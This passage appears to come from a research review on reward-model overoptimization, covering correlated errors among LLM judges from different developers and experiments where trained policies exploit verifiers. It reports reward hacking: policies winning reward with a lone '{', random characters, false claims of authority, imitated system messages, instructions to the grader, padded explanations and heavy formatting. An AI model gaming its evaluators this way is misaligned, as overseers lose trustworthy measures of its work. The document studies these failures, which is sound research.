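The researchers then trained their own reward models on a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma with identical data and settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start of training. With 77,000 preference pairs, it stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training and never closed. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, more data reduced the gap, which largely disappeared at about 100,000. With reward models built on Qwen, Alibaba's open model family, a gap remained even after 100,000 pairs. A gap also remained between two outside reward models trained on more than 630,000 pairs, although their developers had used a training method designed to preserve some of the base model's behaviour.

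This is a useful measure of how much preference data it takes to override a base model. Eisenstein's Helpfulness reward models learned from about 22,000 pairs, so by this standard their pretraining should still have had a strong influence. The comparison is loose because Christian and colleagues trained small adapters, which may preserve more of the base model than full fine-tuning does, and they studied one-word answers and only two dimensions of value.

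They also compared Gemma and Llama language models without any reward model. The log ratio of two language models' probabilities for a response can be treated as a reward, because optimizing the first model for that reward, with a KL penalty, would produce the second. Under a version of this reward that gives more weight to likely words, the step from Gemma to Llama favoured "Freedom" over "Love" in all 21 pairs. The difference mostly grew with model size. If reward models follow the same pattern, a larger gold model from the proxy's family could have the family's preferences more strongly than the proxy does, even when researchers choose it on the assumption that size brings it closer to human preferences.

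These experiments confirm that a reward model retains some of its base model's preferences after training, which is the mechanism needed to explain the T5 results. But a preference for "Freedom" or "Love" isn't an error, and the experiments didn't optimize a policy, so they don't measure how much a gold model on the same base would understate overoptimization.

The base model's influence may extend beyond values to mistakes in reasoning. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested language models that write responses, not reward models, for 32 cognitive biases, such as drifting towards a number mentioned in the question. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on both their own instruction data and each other's, with three random seeds for every combination. This separates the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning data,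 which normally change together.

They then checked whether the resulting models' biases grouped by pretrained model or by instruction data. A standard measure of group separation (from −1 to 1) was 0.104 when grouping by pretrained model, 0.028 by instruction data and 0.014 for random groups. The same pattern appeared in Llama 2 and Mistral models that outside developers had fully fine-tuned. A value of 0.104 is low, so the groups overlap considerably, and OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as pretraining text. Even so, this is consistent with the T5 reward model results. Fine-tuning seeds added some variation, and the pretrained model had a larger effect than the later training data.

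Studies of prompted judges give less clear results. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested two Qwen judges trained in the same way with different seeds, which closely resembles a finetune ensemble. Their errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models, and adding the second judge to a panel increased the effective number of judges by only 0.11. This agrees with Eisenstein's finding that a new fine-tuning seed adds little independent evidence.

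The same study predicted, before collecting the data, that errors would be more correlated within a model family than between families. The correlation within families was 0.19 higher on the UltraFeedback dataset but 0.078 lower on RewardBench. The main panel had five models, each with two prompts, so a pair from one family seems to be one model answering under two prompts. The RewardBench result may therefore show how much a prompt change can alter a judge's errors, and it is weak evidence about two separate models from one family.

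*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) compares separate models as judges of whether fixed evidence supports a claim. A Gemma judge and a Qwen judge of 27 billion parameters made more similar errors than any other two different models in the study, including the large Qwen judge and a Qwen model of 9 billion parameters. The researchers had expected a checker from another family to share fewer errors with the large Qwen judge. Replacing a Qwen checker with a Gemma one reduced neither the overlap in errors nor the share of wrong verdicts that passed the check.

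This result is compatible with the T5 experiment, which held size and accuracy nearly constant and changed only the seed. Two models of similar ability may fail on the same hard cases whatever their pretraining, while a smaller model from one of their families fails on many others. The T5 experiment shows that a gold model with the same pretraining as the proxy will miss errors that a separately pretrained model can reveal. It doesn't guarantee that a gold model from another family will reveal the rest. In the fact-checking study, changing the family made no difference, though the study covered a single task and only a few models.

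## Judges from different companies: how often they err together

Audits larger than the fact-checking study have measured how often models from different companies make the same mistakes. Most find that pairing models across companies removes only a small part of the overlap. The overlap usually depends more on how capable the two models are.

### Separating shared mistakes from shared successes

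Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so their overall agreement is weak evidence about their errors. If two independent models each answer 90% of two-choice questions correctly, both are right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. Two independent models with 50% accuracy agree on only 50%. An audit of shared errors has to correct for the agreement expected from accuracy alone.

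Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often they had picked the same wrong option. They used published answers from two leaderboards, Hugging Face's (349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions) and Stanford's Helm (71 models on 14,042). Models that chose at random among the wrong options would match 12.7% of the time on the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, and a third of the time on Helm's, which have four. The actual averages were 42.3% on Hugging Face and 60% on Helm.

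This measure doesn't account for how often both models err. It also treats all wrong options alike, although, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, some are closer to the truth and good models are more likely to choose them. And it can't be used for judges that pick the better of two responses, because two judges that are both wrong must have picked the same response.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, subtracted the agreement expected by chance. Their measure, chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), is

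(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. Chance agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree if they spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. If two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, their chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.65. If they agree on 75%, CAPA is 0.28. A CAPA of zero would mean that they agree only as often as independent models of the same accuracy.

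Most audits of judges use the correlation between errors, with 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one. Independent judges have a correlation of zero whatever their accuracy. If two judges each err with probability p and their errors have correlation ρ, then

probability that one judge errs when the other has erred = p + ρ(1 − p).

The probability that one judge errs when another does matters most for a gold model, which is useful only if it's right when the proxy is wrong. If both models have an error rate of p = 0.2 and their errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.4, the gold model would repeat 52% of the proxy's errors.

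Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes, and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. This figure may overstate how much the models have in common, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three. Two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular blind spot. But Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, whose errors also include shared outcomes, so the models do seem unusually alike.

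### What a change of developer removes

Kim and colleagues estimated the effect of a shared developer while holding other factors constant. On the Hugging Face questions, two models from the same company picked the same wrong option 6.6 percentage points more often than two models from different companies, and two models with the same architecture did so 7.6 points more often. On Helm, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average picked the same wrong option about 13.5 points more often than two average models.

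Models from different companies can also be closely related. On Helm, a Google model and a model from the company Writer picked the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no public link between the two.

Goel and colleagues found the same effect of ability with CAPA. They sorted 130 open models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models tuned to follow instructions.

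*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on whether one statement follows from another. The judges labeled 1,000 items from each of three datasets. Each item also had labels from 100 people, and a judge's answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority label. On the main dataset, the average error correlation was 0.391, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones by the effective-number formula. On the other two datasets, the equivalent numbers were 2.35 and 2.48. Ten human labels per item were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, so ambiguous items alone don't explain the judges' low figures.

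The correlation in errors was 0.436 between judges from the same developer and 0.389 between judges from different developers. The three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different companies, with Claude and Gemini highest at 0.603. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each developer, the effective number of independent judges fell to 1.93, apparently because the best judges fail on the same hard items.

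Model family made a larger difference in *SynthAVE* (2026), which covers product labelling for online shops. Error correlations averaged 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. Even so, 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes.

Newer and more accurate judges share more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* compares GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 response pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark in which the better response is known. The three judges were right on 92% of the pairs on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.68), which makes them equivalent to 1.41 independent judges. By the formula above, when one of them errs, another errs on the same pair about 60% of the time, compared with 8% of pairs overall. Across the six frontier judges in the study, the correlation was 0.42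 between companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models, so using judges from different companies did not make their errors less correlated.

The estimate is based on only about 32 errors per judge. If 2% of the benchmark's labels were wrong and the judges were right on those pairs, all three would share eight apparent errors that were really label mistakes. But the correlation was just as high, at 0.60, on a set of safety comparisons where label mistakes would matter less because the judges were right only 71% of the time.

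The same study contains the best evidence in favour of gold models. The error correlation between a frontier judge and a small open-weight judge was only 0.07. The open-weight judges erred on about 34% of the RewardBench pairs and the frontier judges on 11%. Together, these figures imply that a frontier judge repeats about 14% of an open-weight judge's errors. A gold model much more capable than the proxy should therefore catch most of the proxy's ordinary mistakes, whichever company built it. Researchers who test small proxies can use such a gold model, but a company training its best model may have no evaluator much more capable than the one supplying the reward.

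### When every judge agrees

A unanimous panel is weaker evidence than researchers often assume. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items in the main dataset and wrong on 29 of those (9.1%). Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. The panel's majority vote matched the human majority on 72.0% of all items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and a predicted 94% for independent judges.

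Pairwise correlations between models' errors don't determine how often a whole panel fails together. Suppose three models answer four equally common types of question. In one case, all three fail on the first type, and only one fails on each of the other types, a different one each time. In another case, none fails on the first type, and two fail on each of the other types, a different pair each time. In both cases, every model errs half the time and any two err together a quarter of the time, so the pairwise correlations are all zero. But all three fail together on a quarter of the questions in the first case and on none in the second.

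Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves the general version of this point and measures how much it matters. Chen ran 67 models from 21 providers on competition maths problems and checked the answers with a program. Of the 330 problems that every model attempted, all 67 models failed on 17, or 5.2% (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%). A statistical model fitted to the average pairwise correlation predicted 2.1%, and one that used each pair's own correlation predicted 2.3%.

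Seventeen problems is a small number, and a wrong answer key or a misread answer would look like a failure shared by all the models. Chen found that an earlier version of the grading program had misjudged one model's accuracy by 26 points. The models were also solving problems, not judging answers. A judge that can't solve a problem may still recognize a wrong solution, so judges could all fail together less often.

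### Judges overrate models that resemble them

Shared errors also distort scores. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each developer as a judge that marked an answer correct whenever it matched the judge's own. These judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. The overstatement was largest for models from the judge's own company. The judges also understated the accuracy of models better than themselves.

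In a more realistic test by Goel and colleagues, nine open-weight judges graded free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 hard questions without seeing the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was right more often on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were more like its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). They note that they haven't shown that similarity causes the higher scores, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without also making it less capable.

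Judges that work in quite different ways can also err together when they apply the same criteria. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three cheap language-model judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) with two "decision models" (TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider), which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. All five applied identical criteria to 5,003 cases with human labels, which covered essays, chemistry answers, dialogue and medical advice.

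When Jev was wrong and most confident, the language-model judges gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For the Decider, it was 86.5% compared with 47.9%. More expensive models from the same vendors also repeated the errors. These percentages probably overstate the judges' faults, because a confident verdict that contradicts the label is also a likely sign that the label is wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch add that human raters may have followed conventions that the written criteria left out. On six of the seven sets with graded scales, Jev and all three language-model judges scored lower on average than people did.

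### What fixed test sets leave out

All of these audits use fixed sets of questions or responses that nobody had optimized against a judge, so their correlations describe an average case. Training shifts a policy toward responses that its proxy overrates, which could make the overlap between the proxy's errors and the gold model's either larger or smaller.

The policy may begin by exploiting faults peculiar to the proxy, which a gold model from another company would catch easily. Consistent with this, Eisenstein and colleagues found that their reward models agreed less about optimized outputs than about ordinary ones. But as a developer repairs those faults, the remaining errors are more likely to be ones that other models also make. The result for Jev's most confident errors suggests that the overlap may be larger on outputs a judge scores with high confidence, and a policy trained to raise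 its proxy's score is likely to produce such outputs.

### A policy trained on one verifier and graded by three

In their rubric study, Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B against one verifier, which applied each prompt's weighted criteria. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the results but was not used in training.

The researchers trained separate policies with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. On responses from the untrained policy, the weak verifier's verdicts matched the panel's majority 82.9% of the time in medicine and 75.8% in science. The strong verifier's verdicts matched it 92.1% of the time in both fields.

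To track exploitation, the researchers compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart. A criterion is newly credited if the verifier accepts it at the current checkpoint but rejected it at the previous one. Then

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria.

If the verifier newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the exploitation rate is 40%. Counting only new credits focuses the measure on what the policy has just learned.

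| Training verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rises from 39% to 65% | rises from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | stays between 15% and 21% | stays between 19% and 28% |

In medicine, the weak verifier's reward kept climbing, while the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to a peak of 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36. The exploitation rate rose by about 25 points for both the 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies. The panel's scores revealed a lot of reward hacking that the weak verifier's scores did not.

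The rise in the rate is better evidence of what the policy has learned than the level of the rate is. A noisy verifier sometimes changes its verdict by chance, and many of its changes from "not met" to "met" will be mistakes even if the policy has learned nothing. This may explain why the rate in science started as high as 63%. The rate didn't rise with the strong verifier, so some of its 15% to 28% may also be noise.

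### How far the panel can stand in for people

Mahmoud and colleagues checked the graders against medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field. They used macro-F1, which gives "met" and "not met" verdicts equal weight regardless of how common each is. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100. A "not met" from all three, which defines the exploitation rate, scored 80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science, no better than a single member.

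If the three judges had made independent mistakes, their unanimous rejections should have been much more reliable than a single judge's. Either the judges share errors, or the experts' labels are too inconsistent for any grader to score much higher. The panel's scores are in the range that pairs of human experts reach on similar benchmarks, so inconsistent labels are a plausible explanation too.

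The strong verifier scored 80.2 and 80.1 against the same experts, level with the panel, so there is little reason to assume that the panel is right when the two disagree. The weak verifier scored 76.3 and 74.5, so there is firmer evidence that it makes extra mistakes. However, the experts graded responses from older GPT-4 models under different rubrics, not responses from the trained policies.

The researchers also sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the kind of mistake:

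- The verifier accepted part of a requirement that had several parts (36.0%).
- It credited something that the response only implied (34.6%).
- It accepted a related topic or concept in place of the exact one (29.4%).

The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the mistakes come from the difficulty of checking rubrics, not from the blind spots of one model. That conclusion is weakened by the fact that both verifiers are OpenAI models. A third OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, described each mistake, and a smaller version of GPT-5.4 then sorted the mistakes by type.

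If the conclusion is right, though, it also applies to the panel. Judges that make the same kinds of mistake less often will still sometimes err together, and those cases aren't counted. The researchers call their exploitation rates lower bounds because a case counts only if the whole panel rejects it, and they write that they "do not rule out shared evaluator failure modes" between the panel and the verifiers.

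They also propose a warning signal that needs no panel. The policy writes responses with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers measure how much less probable those responses are when the policy sees only the question. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four runs, it tracked the panel's reward closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and was smallest within 100 steps of that reward's peak. A developer could use this signal to decide when to stop training without paying for three frontier judges, but couldn't use it to detect errors in the rubric, because the signal depends on the rubric.

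### The error in the rubric

The panel used the same rubrics and grading instructions as the verifier, including a rule that one example is enough when a criterion lists several after "such as", so it couldn't reveal flaws in them. To look for such flaws, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel's three models compare the trained policy with the original one without using the rubric.

In medicine, with the strong verifier, judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without the rubric preferred the original model on 78.4%. The next table gives the average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

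| Quality | Original model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The likely cause is that the rubrics put little weight on errors. About 90% of their weight went to criteria that check whether something is present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, and under 9% to criteria that penalize errors or unwanted content. For example, an answer can get full credit on a criterion for listing three symptoms even if the rest of the answer is wrong. During training, the average response grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, and the policy met more of the criteria for including content but also made more false claims.

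A more accurate verifier reduced the fall in overall quality but didn't remove it. The fall was more than twice as large with the weak verifier as with the strong one in medicine, and about five times as large in science. Even in the best case, science with the strong verifier, the trained policy won only 37.6% of the comparisons without a rubric.

The same three models judged with and without the rubric, so the reversal must come from the rubric or something else in the instructions, not from the models' family. The instructions for judging without a rubric were not neutral either. They included a rating for conciseness and a rule that a response listing many items, several of them wrong, should score below a shorter, fully accurate one. That rule describes the trained policy's weakness almost exactly, so some of its 78.4% loss rate may come from the wording.

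Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the experiment with HealthBench, whose rubrics were written by doctors, and the results support their explanation. These rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to penalizing errors and unwanted content. The two ways of judging chose the same winner on 58.5% of prompts, compared with 27.8% under the training rubrics, and overall quality fell by only 0.24 points. Language models made both sets of judgements, and the researchers didn't ask people to compare the two policies' answers.

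## Checking the evaluator against exact answers and human ratings

Most of these studies, including the rubric study, used another language model as the final reference, and that model may share the proxy's mistakes. A program that compares an answer with a known solution has no pretraining in common with the proxy. People can judge qualities that such a program can't, but the reward models may have learned human mistakes from their training labels.

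### Rules and verifiers

Exact checks are easiest for maths problems with known answers. A rule-based checker uses fixed rules to decide whether the final answer in a response equals the reference answer. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used checkers on maths problems and found that over 99% of the answers they accepted were correct. But the checkers rejected many correct answers written in an unexpected form, such as 45° where the reference was π/4. On one challenging dataset, a checker accepted only 78% of the correct answers. On questions from other fields, such as physics and finance, the three checkers accepted between 35% and 58% of the correct answers.

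Almost all of an exact checker's errors are rejections of correct responses. A response that a judge accepts and the checker rejects may therefore be correct, and counting all such responses as judge errors can overstate how often the judge is wrong.

Developers often add a verifier, a language model that compares the answer with the reference, to recover correct answers that the rules reject. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned one from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on about 20,000 examples in which its verdicts matched GPT-4o's. On answers that the rules had not accepted, the share of its acceptances that were right rose from 68% to 73%, and the share of correct answers it accepted rose from 49% to 62%.

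They then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with each verifier, consulting it only when the rules rejected an answer. After about 450 iterations with the fine-tuned verifier, the training reward rose sharply while the gold reward, computed from GPT-4o's verdicts, fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a lone "{" or a long string of random characters. This did not happen with the base model as the verifier. The policy's best average on maths benchmarks was 55.6% with the fine-tuned verifier, 57.3% with the base model and 55.0% with rules alone.

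GPT-4o exposed these exploits, but it is also a language model. Two people agreed closely with its verdicts on 1,000 ordinary examples, none of which came from a policy optimized to fool a judge. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes a small Qwen policy trained to answer questions using rewards from GPT-4o. Its judged accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, jumped from about 5% to about 95% at around step 400. The policy had learned to win approval with headers, bullets and bold text. Only 6.7% of the responses GPT-4o judged correct contained the reference answer, so about 6% of all responses passed both checks. Searching for the reference answer's text misses paraphrases, but they can't plausibly explain a gap that wide.

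### Predicting which mistake a policy will exploit

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) measured exploitation with a rule-based checker that the policy never saw. They trained the policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, on maths problems with the judge's verdict as its only reward. In a blind hand audit of 200 responses, the checker was right on 195. The other five were correct answers that the policy had not put in the required box.

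They wanted to predict which of a judge's flaws a policy would exploit first. They listed 14 patterns of worthless answer, including a lone "{", random characters, a bare claim that the answer is correct, and the words "Thought process:". Training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy sometimes produces it and the judge sometimes accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiplied the two rates:

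exposure = 256 × (share of the policy's responses that follow the pattern) × (share of problems on which the judge accepts the pattern).

The policy writes 256 responses at each training step, so exposure is the expected number of rewarded exploits per step at the start of training. In one run, 2.13% of responses began with a false claim of authority, such as having analysed the problem "with my advanced algorithms", and the judge accepted this on 61% of problems, for an exposure of 3.3. The judge accepted an empty explanation of why the answer was right on 90% of problems, but the policy wrote one only 0.59% of the time, for an exposure of 1.35. The policy exploited the claim of authority first, although the judge accepted the empty explanation more often.

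Only 19 of the original policy's 174,760 responses followed any of the 14 patterns, so Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned the policy on its own correct answers, replacing 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of them with answers that followed each pattern. Of the 36 main runs, 33 started from these altered policies and three from unaltered controls.

The researchers counted a pattern as exploited when the share of test responses that followed it, failed the hidden check and passed the judge rose by at least five percentage points in two successive evaluations. This happened in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure. It was the one the judge accepted most often in six of those runs, and the one the policy produced most often in only two. In six further runs, the researchers planted only two patterns, chosen so that one had higher exposure and the other was either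 accepted more often by the judge or produced more often by the policy. Exposure predicted the first exploit in all six. In another four runs, they blocked one pattern by rule, and exposure predicted the first exploit in three.

The judges' accuracy on ordinary answers predicted much less. The fine-tuned verifier from Huang's study judged 97.9% of the policy's ordinary answers correctly and its base model 93.3%, with right and wrong answers weighted equally. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs and the base model in one of three. The paired runs started from the same policies, so the policy's initial behavior can't explain the difference.

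All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each response with others to the same prompt. On a hard problem, an accepted exploit is often the only rewarded response in its group, so it receives about 2.6 times the advantage it would get on an easy problem. The policy therefore learns an exploit faster when it can't solve the problem.

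The evidence comes from one small policy and 14 patterns that researchers already knew. Because Lyu and colleagues planted the patterns, the experiment predicts which one comes to dominate when several are present, but not how often a policy discovers them on its own. Exposure also predicts only the first exploit, and in several runs a pattern that the judge accepted more readily later overtook it.

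### How many judges accept the same wrong answers

The fine-tuned verifier is a proxy and its base is a close relative, so comparing them is a useful test of how much a related gold model would catch. Huang and colleagues gave both models, and many others, worthless answers to 471 problems. The table shows the percentage each model accepted for six of the 13 patterns, and the average over all 13. The last three models in the table are a large general Qwen model, a large Qwen model specialized in maths, and xVerify, a 3-billion-parameter verifier that gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning.

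| Worthless answer | Base, 1.5B | Fine-tuned, 1.5B | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-Math-72B | xVerify-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim of authority | 21.7 | 35.0 | 1.3 | 4.5 | 0.2 |
| Imitation of a system message | 1.7 | 32.5 | 10.0 | 32.1 | 0.6 |
| Lone symbols | 23.6 | 29.5 | 0.4 | 18.9 | 0.2 |
| Empty explanation | 25.5 | 27.6 | 0.0 | 37.8 | 1.1 |
| Instruction to the grader | 10.0 | 23.4 | 0.6 | 13.6 | 0.9 |
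| Random characters | 20.8 | 10.6 | 0.0 | 5.1 | 0.0 |
| Average of 13 patterns | 12.3 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 12.0 | 0.4 |

Fine-tuning raised the acceptance rate for 11 of the 13 patterns. Some of these mistakes, such as accepting empty explanations, were already common in the base model, while accepting imitation system messages was almost entirely new. As a gold model, the base model could therefore reveal many of the errors that fine-tuning introduced, but fewer of the errors that the base model already made.

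Some of the difference between the base model and the fine-tuned verifier may come from their prompts, though. The base model's prompt included an instruction to reject nonsensical answers, such as random strings, while the verifier's prompt included the question but no such instruction.

A larger gold model would not necessarily be safer. Qwen2.5-Math-72B has 48 times as many parameters as the fine-tuned verifier, but it accepted imitation system messages just as often and empty explanations more often. The general Qwen2.5-72B rejected nearly everything except imitation system messages. Throughout a training run with xVerify, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's.

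These rates don't show whether two judges accept the same answer to the same problem, but if the rates add up to more than 100%, both judges must accept it on some problems. Lyu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B accepted a lone "{" on 69% of the 471 problems, and Qwen3.6-35B, a newer and larger model, accepted it on 84.7%. Both models must therefore have accepted it on at least 53.7% of the problems. In both two-pattern runs, the policy trained against Qwen2.5-7B, and "{" was the first exploit. If Qwen3.6-35B had been the gold model, it would have accepted at least 78% of the initially rewarded "{" answers, assuming the training problems resemble the audit's.

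Qwen3.8-27B, from the same developer and tested with the same prompt, never accepted "{". A gold model of similar size could therefore have revealed nearly all of these exploits or almost none, depending on which of the two the researcher chose.

One output from the fine-tuned verifier in Huang's study suggests how such an error arises. The reference answer was 0.3 and the policy had answered "{". The verifier treated this as the set {0.3}, which it judged equivalent to 0.3 because the set has only one member. It filled in the missing answer from the reference, and any model that sees the reference alongside the policy's answer could make the same mistake.

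### Lenient and strict errors

Checking a final answer exactly doesn't check the reasons given for it. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which a program can score the reasons too. Each case is an AI agent's request to use a tool, described by ten features such as the target domain and the user's role. A list of rules determines whether the request is allowed or blocked. With only 124,416 possible cases, the program can find every minimal set of features that settles a decision regardless of the others.

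The policy explains a decision by citing features. Its precision is the share of the cited features that belong to some minimal set, and its recall is the largest share of any one minimal set that it cites. The exact score is

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

less penalties for excessive length or a wrong decision. Suppose a decision has one minimal set of three features. An explanation that cites exactly those three scores 1. If it cites eight features, including those three, its recall is still 1 but its precision is 0.375, so it scores 0.55.

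Arunkumar and colleagues corrupted the exact scorer in seven ways and trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against each corrupted version for 150 steps. They also graded every response with the exact scorer but did not use those grades in the reward. The next table shows the exact score on rules kept out of training. Every run started at 0.731, and two numbers in a cell are from two runs.

| Scorer used in training | Typical error | Exact score after training |
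|---|---|---|
| Exact scorer | none | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency: do the cited features settle the decision? | too lenient | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | too lenient | 0.692 |
| Misreads each feature's citation 5% of the time | too strict | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature's citation 15% of the time | too strict | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads each feature's citation 30% of the time | too strict | 0.641 |
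| Uses rules with one missing | too strict | 0.875, 0.840 |

The policy exploited both lenient scorers in the table by padding its explanations. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in the first sufficiency run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the second. At the end of the first run, the sufficiency scorer gave the policy 0.940 on the held-out rules, while the exact score was 0.667. The policy did not exploit the strict scorers in this way, but when the scorer misread 15% or 30% of the citations, the policy ended below its starting score because the reward was too noisy for it to learn much.

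A lenient scorer rewards bad behaviour that the policy can learn, so training moves the policy towards it. A strict scorer gives good behaviour too little reward, which weakens the signal but doesn't push the policy towards any particular exploit. Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each scorer ranked a worse explanation above a better one, allowing for training steps that gave no signal. For the same amount of misranking, the lenient scorers reduced quality 2.3 times as much as the strict ones.

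The direction of this result is more certain than its size. In a second implementation the ratio was 3.2, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 10.5. The sufficiency scorer fell short of exact training by 0.218 in the original experiment but by only 0.017 to 0.096 across ten replications. None of the explanations the researchers tested accounted for the difference.

A gold model that shares a proxy's leniency is dangerous because it can hide the gap between the proxy score and true quality. Suppose sufficiency is the proxy and recall alone is the gold score. The padded explanation that cites eight features scores 1 on both, so the measured gap is zero while the true gap is 0.45. The policy can keep adding irrelevant features without lowering either score. A gold model that is too strict may instead show a gap where there is none. A developer relying on it might stop training too early, but won't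 mistake padding for progress.

### What exact checkers leave out

Exact checks can't grade most of what people ask language models to do. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, call domains such as creative writing "non-verifiable" because no procedure can directly check the quality of the output. No reference answer settles whether a story is moving or whether advice suits the person who asked, and a response can be badly organized even if every sentence is true. Researchers usually use reward models and judges for these tasks, so they have no exact checks where they most need to test a gold model.

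Even when a right answer exists, an exact checker measures only what its designers specified. One of Arunkumar's faulty scorers checked whether the decision was right and ignored the reasons given for it. It did no better than chance at picking the better of two explanations. During training it gave nearly every response full marks, so the policy learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

An exact score can also reward the wrong thing. Arunkumar and colleagues tested their trained policies on real access-control rules that were not used in training. The policy trained with the sufficiency scorer still cited nearly every feature, yet it had the highest average exact score, 0.779, against 0.740 and 0.745 for the two policies trained on the exact scorer. Its precision, 0.702, tied for the lowest. The formula gave enough credit for complete recall to outweigh the unnecessary features. The program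 computed every score correctly, but a person who wanted the actual reason for a decision would probably have preferred a shorter list.

Judges have accepted a lone "{" on maths problems, but this is only indirect evidence about gold models for open-ended writing. Errors may be more common in open-ended work, because judging is harder without a reference answer. The exploits may also be quite different, though, and a gold model might catch them more or less often than it catches false maths answers.

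### Human ratings of optimized summaries

People can grade open-ended quality. OpenAI's researchers used human raters to measure overoptimization in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, two years before Gao and colleagues replaced the raters with a gold model. They optimized a series of policies against an early version of their reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with those Reddit users had written for their own posts.

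With light optimization, labellers preferred the new summaries more often, as the reward model predicted. With stronger optimization, their preference fell while the predicted preference kept rising, and eventually the reward model's predictions were anticorrelated with human preferences. Because people judged the summaries, a blind spot shared by GPT-3 models could not have hidden the fall.

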